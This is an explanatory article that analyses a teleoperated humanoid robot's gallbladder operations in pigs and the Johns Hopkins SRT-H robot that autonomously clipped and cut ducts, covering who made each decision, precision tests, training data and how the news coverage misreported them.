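The researchers' account is much more likely to be right. They were in the room, and their version is more specific about which operation the second robot joined and what it did there. Their other figures also fit it. They count four short pauses in the second operation, and attribute such pauses to the bedside assistant adjusting the camera and instruments. A second robot would have needed calibrating too, yet the number of deployments fell from eight to four. ScienceAlert, which interviewed two of the surgeons, also describes the second robot as a brief addition. Whoever wrote the announcement probably knew that the team had tried both a human assistant and a robot assistant, and mistook the two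 arrangements for two operations. Photographs of both arrangements accompany the announcement, so the mistake would have been easy to make.

The two versions imply different things about how much human help the robot needed. The team only tried having a robot hold a camera and some tissue for a short time. If two humanoids had done a whole operation between them, they would have shown that a robot could replace the person at the bedside.

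It is unclear who controlled the second robot. The console had two hand controllers, and the first robot's two instruments needed both. The American College of Surgeons says that a remote surgeon controlled both robots but doesn't explain how. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, writes that two surgeons controlled the main robot, which may be a misreport of one surgeon controlling each robot. The second robot was almost certainly not acting by itself. UC San Diego's article describes both robots as teleoperated, and in it Yip says the laboratory hopes to develop an autonomous surgical assistant.

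The console surgeon's identity is also uncertain. UC San Diego says that Liu teleoperated the robot during the study, but a photograph in the same article shows Ryan Broderick, the interim director of the university's Center for the Future of Surgery, controlling a robot from the console during a gallbladder removal. ScienceAlert names Broderick as the operating surgeon, while Outlook Business' *Who Is Surgie* names Liu. Liang and colleagues report a single console surgeon for both operations, so at least one of these descriptions is imprecise. Liu may have operated the robot in the bench tests or controlled the second humanoid. The surgeon's identity does not affect the question of autonomy.

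### Who decided what

The table below lists the steps of the operation in order and separates each decision from the physical work. "Probably" marks an inference where the team does not name the person.

| Step | Who decided | Who or what did the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anaesthesia | Veterinarian | Veterinarian |
| Placing the four ports | Senior surgeons and fellows | The same people, by hand |
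| Measuring where the ports were | Engineers, who designed the procedure | Software, using the robot's head camera |
| Positioning the robot | Surgeons and engineers together | Surgeons and engineers |
| Aiming the camera | Bedside assistant, probably at the console surgeon's request | Assistant's hands; a second humanoid for a short time in the first operation |
| Holding tissue aside | Bedside assistant, probably at the console surgeon's request | Assistant's hands; the second humanoid for the same short time |
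| Dissecting the hepatocystic triangle | Console surgeon | Humanoid, copying the surgeon's hands |
| Judging the critical view of safety | Console surgeon, perhaps with the assistant | Human eyes, on the camera image |
| Clipping the duct and artery | Surgeons | Probably the bedside assistant, by hand |
| Cutting the duct and artery | Surgeons | Not reported; probably the bedside assistant |
| Peeling the gallbladder off the liver | Console surgeon | Humanoid, copying the surgeon's hands |
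| Stopping the bleeding and clearing the bile | Surgeons | Suction and heat; the team does not say who held the instruments |
| Pausing to recalibrate | Console surgeon, at any time; perhaps also engineers or a software warning | Surgeons and engineers |
| Converting to ordinary surgery | Surgeons, using criteria set in advance | Not needed |
| Arm posture and joint angles | Software | The humanoid's motors |

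The AI made none of the surgical decisions. It did not identify structures, choose what to cut, or choose an instrument's path. "AI" is probably not the right word for the instrument software, since the team describes no trained network in it.

The team paused when the measured port positions had drifted too far, the view got worse, an instrument behaved unexpectedly, or the surgeon wanted to stop. During a pause, the robot held its instruments still while people checked the system. The software was already tracking the ports, so it could have warned the team about drift, but the team does not say whether it did or whether somebody noticed the drift. Even an automatic warning would have been far from surgical autonomy, because people would still have decided whether to pause.

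People also did all the monitoring that the team describes. Using the humanoid added to that work because the surgeon had to watch for the robot's errors as well as the usual surgical ones.

### How news reports described it

Most news reports mentioned that surgeons controlled the robots, but some of those reports still gave readers the wrong idea about who was in charge.

In one operation, a surgeon at the console led through the humanoid robot, and a second doctor assisted. ABC News wrongly wrote that the robot "led" and a surgeon assisted, although a photo caption in the same article describes the robots as "guided by surgeons". The university's announcement probably encouraged the error by describing the team as a humanoid and "a human surgeon acting as an assistant". A reader who overlooks the word "teleoperated" could easily conclude that the robot was in charge.

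Fox News' *Humanoid robot surgeons perform first-ever remote surgery, raising AI privacy concerns* is much better than its misleading headline. It correctly states that the robots copied the surgeons' movements and made no medical decisions. It also mentions that a London surgeon had already removed a patient's prostate cancer from 1,500 miles away with a specialised robot, so the pig operations were not the first remote surgery. However, it overstates the humanoids' role by saying that they helped to place the clips.

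Outlook Business reported that, despite descriptions of an AI-powered surgical robot, a trained surgeon controlled every movement and the robot did nothing autonomously. This is correct about the robot's movements, but Outlook Business also wrongly reported that one surgeon both operated the robot and assisted in the first procedure, when two different people did these jobs.

ScienceAlert came closest to the team's own account. It described one surgeon at the console, another doctor at the bedside and a second robot that joined briefly. Yip's shorter description to Oitzman, that the humanoid was "an avatar for the doctor", was also accurate.

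## How precise the remotely controlled humanoid was

Before operating on pigs, the San Diego team tested how closely the robot's instruments followed commands. When the software traced a set path with nobody steering, the instrument tip could stray from it by about a centimetre. People also steered the robot by eye in two training exercises. In one, they made about as few mistakes as with a da Vinci research robot, but in the other they made several times as many as with a commercial da Vinci. They were slower with the humanoid in both exercises.

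### Delay

Liang and colleagues filmed the operator's hand and the robot at 120 frames per second and found that the robot lagged the hand by about 156 milliseconds. They cite 150 milliseconds as the delay surgical robots should stay under. The 6-millisecond difference is shorter than a single frame, which lasts about 8 milliseconds, so the robot was roughly at the limit. The control software accounted for only about 24 milliseconds of the lag, and the network and motors presumably accounted for most of the rest.

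The surgeon experiences a delay longer than the measured 156 milliseconds, because the measurement stops at the robot's wrist. It leaves out the time the picture takes to travel from the laparoscope to the headset, which the team does not report. Even 156 milliseconds is noticeable, because a tip moving at 30 millimetres per second would trail the surgeon's hand by almost 5 millimetres. Ryan Broderick told ScienceAlert that there was "some notable latency" during the operations, but also said the robot felt very similar to commercial ones.

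### Lines and circles

To measure accuracy, the team put a reflective marker on the instrument's tip and tracked it with motion-capture cameras. The software directed the tip along a straight line 100 millimetres long and a circle 80 millimetres across, three times each.

The team did not compare the tip's path with the commanded path point by point, because lining up the cameras' coordinates with the robot's would have added errors of its own. Instead, it fitted a line or circle to the measured points and calculated how far the points strayed from the fit. The result is a root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight:

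$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

For the line, $d_i$ is the distance of point $i$ from the best-fitting straight line, and the error was 1.30 millimetres. For the circle, $d_i = r_i - 40$ millimetres, where $r_i$ is the point's distance from the best-fitting centre, and the error was 10.40 millimetres, about a quarter of the radius. The tip stayed close to a flat plane (1.23 millimetres), so nearly all the circle's error was in its size or shape.

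The line result isn't comparable to the accuracy of roughly 1 millimetre that the team quotes for clinical robots, although the figures look close, because the line test only measures straightness. A straight line in the wrong place or direction would have scored zero error. The test also ignored length, and the recorded lines were about 94 millimetres long instead of 100. The circle test fixes the radius in advance, so it does detect errors of size. This is probably part of the reason the circle error was so much larger, and it makes the circle the better guide to how far the tip can be from where the software puts it. However, an 80-millimetre circle is bigger than most movements in a gallbladder dissection, and smaller movements should usually produce smaller errors.

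The team attributes most of the inaccuracy to the software's model of the instrument. The manufacturer doesn't publish the tools' dimensions, so the engineers measured the shaft and hinges by hand, and any mistake made the calculated position of the tip less accurate. The camera's estimate of the trocar's position and orientation added more error, which the lever effect magnified. Neither problem is inherent to humanoids. The team suggests using instruments with published dimensions and finding better ways to locate the trocars.

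### Reach

The team also calculated how much of the abdomen the instruments could reach. For each of several trocar positions, a program tried a dense grid of hand positions, discarded those that the arm's joints couldn't reach or that caused a collision, and calculated where the instrument's tip would be for the rest.

The reachable region is roughly a cone with its point at the trocar. For comparison, the team modelled the reach of the dVRK, the research version of the da Vinci, as a cone with a rounded base. That cone is 20 centimetres long and 100 degrees wide at the point, with a volume of 5,985 cubic centimetres. The humanoid came close to this for some trocar positions but fell well short for others, particularly when the trocar was near the robot's chest and the arms had to fold up.

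The team concludes that surgeons would have to change where they place the trocars. They used the usual layout for robotic surgery in the pigs, which may be one reason they had to keep moving the robot.

### Rings and pegs

The team then compared doing two exercises with a da Vinci system, with the humanoid, and by hand. Each participant used all three methods in random order, after about five minutes of practice on each.

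Twelve novices and six surgeons did the ring exercise. They picked up a rubber ring from a peg, passed it to the other instrument and put it on the opposite peg, then repeated this with another ring. The team gave penalty points for mistakes, from 2 for a failed pick-up to 5 for dropping a ring. The da Vinci system in the study was the dVRK.

The peg exercise comes from Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS), an American training and examination programme. The participants, eight junior and five senior surgeons, moved six small objects across a board, passing each object from one instrument to the other, and then moved them all back. The da Vinci system was a commercial model, the Xi.

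| Average result | Da Vinci | Humanoid | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rings: time | 43 s | 75 s | 64 s |
| Rings: penalty score | 4.6 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Pegs: time | 118 s | 560 s | 878 s |
| Pegs: number of errors | 1.3 | 6.3 | about 17 |

(The last figure is calculated from the team's separate averages for junior and senior surgeons. Those averages match the overall ones only if the team counted 12 surgeons on each robot and 11 by hand, so a few junior surgeons' results seem to be missing.)

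The humanoid's penalty score for the rings was almost identical to the dVRK's. People using the humanoid dropped rings about four times as often and overstretched them on the pegs three times as often, but they bumped into things less than half as often, perhaps because they were moving more slowly. Without the collisions, the humanoid's penalties would have been roughly double the dVRK's. The similar scores therefore depend on how many points the team gave a collision, and a surgeon might reasonably care more about dropping and stretching tissue.

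Novices took 44 seconds longer with the humanoid than with the dVRK, while surgeons took only 7 seconds longer. The novice results match to the last decimal place those that Liang and colleagues had already published in *LapSurgie*, so they aren't new evidence.

The humanoid did much worse on the peg task. Even the senior surgeons averaged 273 seconds with the humanoid and 78 with the Xi. The team suggests that this is because the Xi is a more mature machine than the dVRK. The peg task also requires more varied wrist movements, which would expose errors in the model of the instrument's hinges.

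The team's scoring makes this gap look smaller than it is. A common FLS formula is $300 - t - 10e$, where $t$ is the time in seconds and $e$ is the number of errors. At 560 seconds, the humanoid's average would be far below zero. To avoid negative scores, the team used

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e - e_{\min}}{e_{\max} - e_{\min}}\right)$$

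where $e$ now counts only dropped objects, and the minimum and maximum values come from the participants themselves. The humanoid gets 85 out of 100 on this scale, against 98 for the Xi and 70 by hand. That sounds like a comfortable pass, but the worst participants set the bottom of the scale, and the junior surgeons averaged more than 20 minutes by hand.

### Does the humanoid beat surgeons working by hand?

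Twenty minutes is much longer than people usually take for this exercise. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) sets trainees a target of 48 seconds, based on two experts' performance, in its *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014). At the 2017 SAGES meeting, Kunda, Gruner and Movitz reported that 139 surgical trainees averaged 102 seconds and that the slowest took 261. *Data based self study guidelines for the fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery examination* reports an average of 80 seconds among 988 people who passed the FLS exam.

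The San Diego surgeons were slow by hand because they used the same kind of wristed ArtiSential instruments as the robot, rather than the straight ones most surgeons know. The team doesn't report whether any of them had used these instruments before, and five minutes is very little practice with tools that take a long time to master.

A randomised trial in Dresden gives a good idea of how much this matters. Bereuter, Ceron Malpica and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments*, trained 53 medical students on either straight or ArtiSential instruments, over three sessions with up to half an hour per task. They then tested everyone on a version of the peg exercise with both kinds. Here are their median times alongside the averages from the other studies:

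| Who | Instruments | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGES training target | Straight, by hand | 48 s |
| San Diego senior surgeons | Da Vinci Xi | 78 s |
| People who passed the FLS exam | Straight, by hand | 80 s |
| Dresden students trained on straight instruments | Straight, by hand | 83 s |
| American surgical trainees | Straight, by hand | 102 s |
| Dresden students trained on ArtiSential | ArtiSential, by hand | 167 s |
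| San Diego senior surgeons | Humanoid | 273 s |
| Dresden students trained on straight instruments | ArtiSential, by hand | 413 s |
| San Diego senior surgeons | ArtiSential, by hand | 450 s |

The senior surgeons took 450 seconds by hand, close to the 413 seconds taken by students who knew how to do the exercise but had trained on different tools. The surgeons also rated their frustration at 8.6 out of 10 and the mental demand at 8.8. These ratings are high for experienced surgeons doing a beginners' exercise, which suggests that they were not used to the instruments.

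The humanoid made a difficult tool easier to use, which is a real achievement. The comparison is a fair test of whether the robot's software helps people control that tool, but it doesn't show that the humanoid beats ordinary keyhole surgery. Senior surgeons using the humanoid took more than three times as long as students using straight instruments after a few hours' training. These were different groups in different laboratories, but the gap is much too big for that to explain it.

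The choice of instruments matters because the team presents the humanoid as a way to bring robotic surgery to hospitals that can't afford a da Vinci, where surgeons would otherwise mostly use straight instruments. The team could settle the question with little extra work by repeating the exercise with straight instruments as a fourth condition. Wristed tools might still be better for tasks that need more dexterity, such as suturing at an awkward angle, but neither exercise tests that.

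### "Just as precise"

The paper Shanglei Liu co-wrote describes the teleoperated humanoid as notably slower and less accurate than the Xi, and surgeons made almost five times as many errors with the humanoid in the peg task. Liu told UC San Diego that a procedure with the humanoid is just as precise as one with a specialised surgical robot, but this is wrong as a statement about the machine.

Liu's claim is better read as being about the procedure, which a surgeon and a robot carry out together. A surgeon who watches the screen and takes enough time may get the tip to the right place with either machine. The ring exercise gives this reading some support, because the six surgeons had a lower penalty score with the humanoid (2.6) than with the dVRK (3.8), though six people are too few to establish that the humanoid was better. The surgeon's completion of two delicate dissections in pigs also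 fits this reading. But the team didn't operate on any pigs with a da Vinci for comparison, so nobody knows whether those dissections were as precise as they would have been with one.

Even on this interpretation, the surgeon has to work harder with the humanoid to get the same result. The senior surgeons rated the effort of the peg exercise 5.6 out of 10 with the humanoid and 2.2 with the Xi.

### The surgeon corrects the robot's errors

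The robot had a centimetre of error on a circle, but it could still clear fat from around a bile duct because the surgeon only needs it to move in roughly the right direction on command.

Suppose every movement is off by a quarter of its length, about the same proportion as in the circle test. The surgeon wants to move the tip 20 millimetres and it ends up 5 millimetres from the target. The surgeon sees this and moves the remaining 5 millimetres, which leaves an error of 1.25 millimetres. Another correction leaves about 0.3. In general, if each movement is off by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its length, the error after $k$ movements towards a target at distance $d$ is

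$$e_k = \varepsilon^k d$$

In practice surgeons adjust continuously rather than in separate steps, but the principle is the same.

Corrections take time, and the delay makes each one slower. A surgeon reacting to an out-of-date picture may correct for a gap that the instrument is already closing, and overshoot. The safe response is to slow down, which fits the ring results, where people were about as accurate with the humanoid as with the dVRK but took much longer. Liang and colleagues write that delay and motion errors demand more skill from the operator. If the software misjudges the trocar's position and the instrument's tip suddenly jumps several millimetres, it may tear something before the surgeon can react.

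An autonomous policy would have to take over this work as well as the surgical decisions. The work is easy to overlook because a skilled operator does it without much thought. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026), a teleoperated G1 held the camera while a surgeon operated on a human cadaver. The team notes that the operator met the cognitive demands "for now".

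A policy that planned a long movement and carried it out without checking the camera image would be subject to the full error found in the bench tests. If it instead moved in short steps and checked the image after each one, it could correct its errors as a surgeon does, but only if it had been trained to estimate the gap between the tip and the tissue from the image. The policy's computing time would add to the delay.

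Relying on the robot's own estimate of where the instrument's tip is would be unsafe, because that estimate comes from a faulty model of the instrument. If the software has the shaft length wrong, it will calculate that the tip has reached the target when the camera shows that it hasn't. The same errors would end up in recordings of the robot's movements, making them harder to use for training.

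## The 2025 robot that clipped and cut by itself

A year before the San Diego study appeared, a robot at Johns Hopkins University was already moving in short steps and using new camera images for each one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that it had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders with nobody steering it. The gallbladders came from dead pigs (ex vivo). The robot was a dVRK Si, a research version of the da Vinci. The team calls its software the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H. A transformer is a type of neural network, and "hierarchical" means that one network gives instructions to another.

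### One phase of the operation, in 17 tasks

The robot did only the clipping and cutting in a gallbladder removal, which comes after the dissection of the hepatocystic triangle and before the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver. Several accounts wrongly credit it with the whole procedure. ZME Science reported a full operation with no human help in its headline, and *SutureBot* (2025), a paper on autonomous stitching, describes the system as completing cholecystectomy procedures. The team's own project page, *SRT-H* (2025), probably added to the confusion, because it captions a video "Cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal procedure)" and explains only further down that the work covers the clipping and cutting.

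*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the recordings that the team used for training and divides this phase into 17 tasks. The first is to grasp the neck of the gallbladder and pull it taut. Next come three clips and a cut on the left tube, then the same on the right. Moving the instrument back to its starting position after each clip or cut counts as a separate task, which accounts for the other eight.

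The first clip goes low on the tube, the second goes close to the first, and the third goes at the top, near the gallbladder. The scissors then cut between the second and third, according to *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of how to evaluate surgical policies automatically. Majumder and colleagues use the same arrangement.

The instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which were typically the cystic duct and the cystic artery, respectively. People had already decided which tubes to clip, and the robot's software did not have to tell the duct from the artery. It treated both the same way and always started on the left.

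### What people did first

Hansen and colleagues describe how people prepared each gallbladder for recording. The tests presumably started with gallbladders arranged in much the same way, since the policy had trained only on that arrangement.

The gallbladders arrived still attached to the liver. A person dissected the hepatocystic triangle with da Vinci forceps until the critical view of safety was visible. The team discarded about 10% of the specimens for reasons such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched unusually, and kept only those in which the artery and duct could be separated.

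People then had one of the robot's arms hold the tissue almost upright, as in an operation on a person, and put a rack underneath to stop it tearing. Once they had found a good position, that arm and the camera stayed still. A clamp on the end of the cystic duct kept bile from running out. An open frame, with ports where a surgeon would put them, replaced the abdominal wall and made it easy to reach in and change tools.

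### Two networks and an instruction in words

The high-level policy determines what the robot should do next. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research published by DeepLearning.AI, it runs every three seconds on the five most recent images from the da Vinci's camera. It produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", from a set of 18
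- a correction flag, which is either true or false

The low-level policy receives the task instruction when the flag is false and only the correction instruction when it is true.

As far as the summary describes it, the high-level policy's only record of the operation is the last few images, so it has to use the clips visible in them to determine whether the second or third clip comes next. That is reasonable on a clean specimen, but if blood or smoke covered a clip, the network could misidentify which step the operation has reached.

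The low-level policy turns the instruction into movement. Besides the main camera's image, it receives images from two small cameras that the team mounted on the instruments to improve depth perception. One pretrained network converts the images into features, which are numbers describing what is in them, and another converts the instruction into a list of numbers $z$. The instruction then adjusts the image features through a method called FiLM, whose standard form is

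$$F'_c = \gamma_c(z)\,F_c + \beta_c(z)$$

Here $F_c$ is one set of image features, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a multiplier and an offset that the network learned to calculate from the instruction. An instruction about the left tube can strengthen the features that help locate it and weaken others, so the same image leads to a different movement when the instruction changes.

The policy outputs about two seconds of motion for both arms, including the opening of the jaws. The robot carries out only the first part, roughly 30 time steps when grasping and 20 when clipping or cutting, before the policy calculates a new movement from new images. The team recorded its demonstrations at 30 steps per second. If the policy's steps are the same length, the robot moves for about a second at a time when grasping and two-thirds of a second when clipping or cutting.

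Because the high-level policy instructs the low-level policy in words, a person can do so too. Someone who sees the gripper going wrong can say "move the right gripper away from me", and the low-level policy can act on it as if it came from the high-level policy. The team considers this kind of steering important for safety. However, the corrections give a direction but no distance, so the low-level policy has to estimate the distance from the images.

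### One clip, from instruction to correction

Before the robot places the first clip on the left tube, for example, a person loads the clip applier, which is on the right arm at its starting position. The left arm is holding the gallbladder by the neck. The high-level policy outputs the instruction to place the first clip on the left tube, with the flag set to false. The low-level policy then outputs a movement in which the left arm keeps the neck taut, to hold the tubes apart, and the right arm brings the open applier towards the left tube. The robot carries out the first fraction of a second of this movement, and the low-level policy then calculates the next movement from new images.

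If the jaws end up around both tubes, as happened in one of the team's videos, closing them would clip the duct and artery together. At its next update, the high-level policy sets the flag to true and outputs a correction, perhaps to move the right gripper back. This correction replaces the low-level policy's instruction to place a clip. When the applier is clear of the second tube, the flag returns to false, the original instruction is restored, and the applier approaches the left tube again.

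*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* lists the criteria for success in this task. The applier must surround the left tube, close, and open again with the clip still on the tube. The right arm must then return to its starting position, and the left arm must ease its pull on the gallbladder. After that, the robot waits for a person to load the next clip.

The robot has little time to correct a mistake. The high-level policy updates every three seconds, and the recorded demonstrations last about four seconds on average, so a fast-moving applier might get only one or two updates before it closes. The low-level policy keeps adjusting the movement between updates. The team's videos also show corrections of a missed grasp and an overshooting applier, and all three corrections came in time.

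### Who demonstrated the tasks

The robot learned from recordings that combine pictures from four cameras (counting the main camera as two, one for each eye) with kinematic data, including the angles of the robot's joints. People often say that it learned from videos of surgeons, which leaves out the kinematic data. Hansen and colleagues say that large public collections of gallbladder videos, such as Cholec80, are unsuitable for this kind of training because they contain only video.

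The demonstrators were two research assistants with no clinical role, trained by a surgical resident. Each worked at a teleoperation console much like the San Diego surgeon's. To keep the recordings consistent, the video headset also showed a line where the tubes should be and boxes marking the instruments' starting positions.

The two assistants recorded 34 gallbladders. The times and averages below are calculated from Hansen and colleagues' totals.

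| | Ordinary demonstrations | Recovery demonstrations | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 13,188 | 5,155 | 18,343 |
| Total time | 14.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 21.4 hours |
| Average length | 4.0 s | 4.7 s | 4.2 s |

Other accounts of the same experiment give smaller numbers. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports about 17 hours and 16,000 demonstrations, also from 34 gallbladders. The most likely explanation is that the published collection includes some recordings that the team didn't use for training.

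One of the two assistants recorded 94% of the demonstrations, on 31 of the gallbladders, so the policy learned mostly from one person's way of placing a clip. This matters less than it would for dissection, because clipping an exposed tube requires little medical judgement once somebody has chosen the tube. But the policy couldn't learn from these recordings how different surgeons handle the same difficulty.

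A duct can be cut only once, so the team needed a way to get many recordings from each specimen. It disabled the latch on most of the clips so that the demonstrator could close the applier on the tube and take it off again. For cuts, the demonstrator put the scissors around the tube without closing them fully, and the team edited the recorded jaw motion so that the scissors closed smoothly all the way. Only the last recording of each task used a working clip or a real cut. Each gallbladder provided an average of about 23 ordinary recordings of each task, and the work on one specimen could take several hours.

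The data were not collected consistently. One instrument camera was upside down throughout the second gallbladder, and others were at slightly different angles for the first several. From the ninth gallbladder on, the demonstrators pulled the neck taut while grasping it instead of waiting until the first clip, because the team expected this to make the policy safer and more successful. People chose how to divide the operation into tasks and changed the division when they found a better one.

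### Why a quarter of the demonstrations began with a mistake

To make the recovery demonstrations, the assistants deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing the gallbladder with the grasper or misaligning the clip applier, and then recorded themselves correcting the error and finishing the task. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes these corrections as moments when surgeons revised their actions, but the project page and the dataset paper both show that the demonstrators staged them.

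A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of how to get out of trouble. It makes a small error, the next image is unlike anything in its training, and its next movement is likely to be worse. The problem grows with the length of the operation. If each task succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot recovers from a failed attempt with probability $r$, the chance of completing all 17 tasks is

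$$P = \big(p + (1-p)\,r\big)^{17}$$

assuming that the tasks are independent and the robot gets one attempt at recovery. With $p = 0.95$ and no recovery, the robot would finish about 42% of the time. If it recovered from nine errors in ten, it would finish about 92% of the time. Raising $p$ to 0.99 without any recovery would achieve only 84%. These numbers are illustrative, but they explain why the team put so much work into recovery instead of trying to eliminate every error.

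The recovery system only works for errors the robot can undo. The robot can pull back an applier that has gone too far, but it cannot reverse a cut in the wrong place. The system therefore offers more protection while the robot approaches the tube than when it cuts. The project page rightly limits its argument to "small, non-critical mistakes".

Kim and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system one at a time to test how much each contributed. They compared the versions on success rate, duration and ability to recover. One version had no corrective instructions, so the low-level policy received only the name of the task. Another had no cameras on the instruments. A third replaced the two networks with one that converted images directly into movement.

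The fourth version left out a final stage of training for the high-level policy, based on a method called DAgger. In DAgger, a person supplies the right answers for situations the policy gets into as it runs, and the engineers add those answers to the training data. The training then covers the policy's own errors as well as the staged ones, which people thought of in advance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical approach made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. The benefit comes from both the training data and the arrangement of the networks, because the correction flag is useful only if the training recordings separate normal work from recovery. The team stored the two kinds of recordings in different folders and used the folder to set the flag.

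### The eight test gallbladders

The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one, placing 48 clips and making 16 cuts in total. Nobody steered or corrected the instruments. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, so it made regular errors even though it completed every task. Eight gallbladders are too few to show that the failure rate is low.

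*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports the accuracy of the high-level policy's three outputs, including 97% for the next task and 95% for the correction flag. Recovery demonstrations make up about 32% of the recorded time in the published collection. If the accuracy test had a similar mix, a program that never flagged a correction would have scored about 68% on the flag, well below the policy's 95%.

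The policy chose the expected corrective instruction from 18 options only 70% of the time. The robot could succeed anyway because a wrong correction usually delays it by only a few seconds. The instrument moves a little in an unhelpful direction, the next images show that it is still out of place, and the policy tries again. Near a fragile vessel, the same wrong movement could do damage before the next update.

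The team also compared the robot with one expert surgeon. The researchers modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same specimens. The robot moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The comparison was preliminary and is better evidence about efficiency than safety. It couldn't show whether the surgeon's clips would have held better or worse than the robot's, because neither applied working clips.

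In a separate demonstration, the team put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood, and the robot performed well even though it had not trained on tissue that looked like this. The result suggests that the policy doesn't depend on the exact colours in its training images. A bleeding artery is much harder to deal with than dye, because fresh blood keeps flowing, can cover the camera and the tubes, and has to be stopped.

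During the tests, the robot paused whenever it needed a new clip or a different tool, and a person supplied it, a job a scrub nurse would normally do. The task sequence requires seven of these pauses per gallbladder, four to reload the clip applier and three to swap between the applier and scissors. ZME Science lists tool-switching among the robot's actions, but the robot only brought the instrument back and waited. "Without human intervention" fairly describes the instrument movements during each task, but not the experiment as a whole.

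### Beside the humanoid operations

The table sets the steps of the San Diego operations beside those of the Johns Hopkins experiment.

| Step | San Diego, living pigs | Johns Hopkins, organs from dead pigs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the ports | Surgeons and fellows, by hand | Not needed; an open frame held the ports |
| Aiming the camera | Mostly the bedside assistant | People set it once and it stayed still |
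| Holding the gallbladder | Mostly the bedside assistant | One robot arm in a fixed position; a second arm under the policy's control |
| Dissecting the hepatocystic triangle | Console surgeon, through the humanoid | People, beforehand |
| Judging the critical view of safety | Console surgeon | People, beforehand |
| Choosing which tubes to clip | Surgeons | People, by selecting and preparing specimens with two separate tubes |
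| Placing the clips | Probably the bedside assistant, by hand | The policy |
| Cutting the duct and artery | Probably the bedside assistant, by hand | The policy |
| Noticing and correcting a bad movement | Console surgeon | The policy |
| Loading clips and changing tools | People | People |
| Peeling the gallbladder off the liver | Console surgeon, through the humanoid | Not attempted |
| Dealing with blood and bile | Surgeons | No bleeding; a clamp held back the bile |

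The two experiments hardly overlap, because the autonomous robot mainly did the part of the operation that people did by hand in the humanoid experiment. The difference was mostly due to equipment, since the Johns Hopkins team could use the da Vinci's own clip applier. It doesn't mean that clipping is too hard for a teleoperated humanoid, or that dissection is too hard for an autonomous policy.

In San Diego, too, clipping took much less time than clearing the triangle and peeling off the gallbladder. A robot that could only clip and cut would therefore save a surgeon little time, even if it worked perfectly.

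Other researchers have worked on the longer steps. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the boundary of the tissue in the camera image, grasps and stretches the gallbladder with one arm, and dissects with the other. The team tested it on pig livers ex vivo and found that it made dissection more precise and consistent. The system handles tasks such as outlining the organs and choosing where to grip separately, instead of training one policy to go from images to movement. Running SRT-H after this system would work only if the dissection left the two tubes as cleanly exposed as people left them at Johns Hopkins.

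SRT-H is hard to place on Yang and colleagues' scale. It did more than the usual Level 2 robot, since nobody had to start each clip or cut separately. But it followed a single fixed sequence, so it didn't offer the alternative strategies for a person to approve that Level 3 requires, and it made none of the medical decisions that define Level 4. Kim and colleagues call it "step-level autonomy", which describes it better than any of the numbered levels.

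### How much does the robot understand?

Axel Krieger, one of the study's authors, told Reuters that the work moves the field from robots that execute specific tasks to ones that "truly understand surgical procedures". ZME Science repeats the claim.

The evidence doesn't show that SRT-H understood the operation. It tracked its place in a sequence and detected when an instrument was out of place, which are both advances over a robot that repeats a fixed movement. But a surgeon who understands this operation knows why the two tubes must be the cystic duct and cystic artery, and stops if they might not be. The team removed such cases before the robot could encounter them. The published descriptions also mention no output for stopping the software from clipping when the anatomy looked wrong. A specimen with the common bile duct where the left tube should be would have been a good test of understanding,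 because a policy could have followed its instructions correctly and still clipped that duct.

*SutureBot* also objects, correctly, that the tasks take notably less dexterity than suturing. The clip applier has to reach the right place and close, while stitching involves picking up a curved needle, driving it through tissue, handing it from one instrument to the other and tying a knot. This limits what the experiment shows about robotic skill in general, but it is hardly a reason not to use the robot for clipping.

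The more serious problem for use in surgery is the difference between the laboratory and a living body. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions bleeding, breathing and objects that block the camera's view. Breathing would shift the tubes while the robot was carrying out a movement calculated from an earlier image. Short movements limit the error, but the policy's training included no steady motion of this kind. On a patient, the cameras on the instruments would also have to fit through the ports along with the tools, whereas the open frame at Johns Hopkins left plenty of room for them.

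The team argues on its project page that every learned system makes mistakes, so a surgical robot should be able to recover from small ones and be easy for a person to interrupt and guide. Ideally, each intervention would also become new training data. This is a sensible answer to doubts about misplaced instruments, since a surgeon watching the screen could correct the robot with a few words. But the surgeon could catch a wrongly identified duct only by checking the anatomy before every cut, which would leave the most important decision in the operation with the surgeon.

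## Robots that have operated on living animals by themselves

Research teams in the United States, Hong Kong and South Korea have had robots choose their own instrument movements in living animals. This is harder than operating on a gallbladder from a dead pig, which stays where people put it, because living tissue moves with every breath, bleeds when cut and can swell during the operation. The robots did much smaller jobs than removing a gallbladder, and people still made some of the decisions.

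### What living tissue adds

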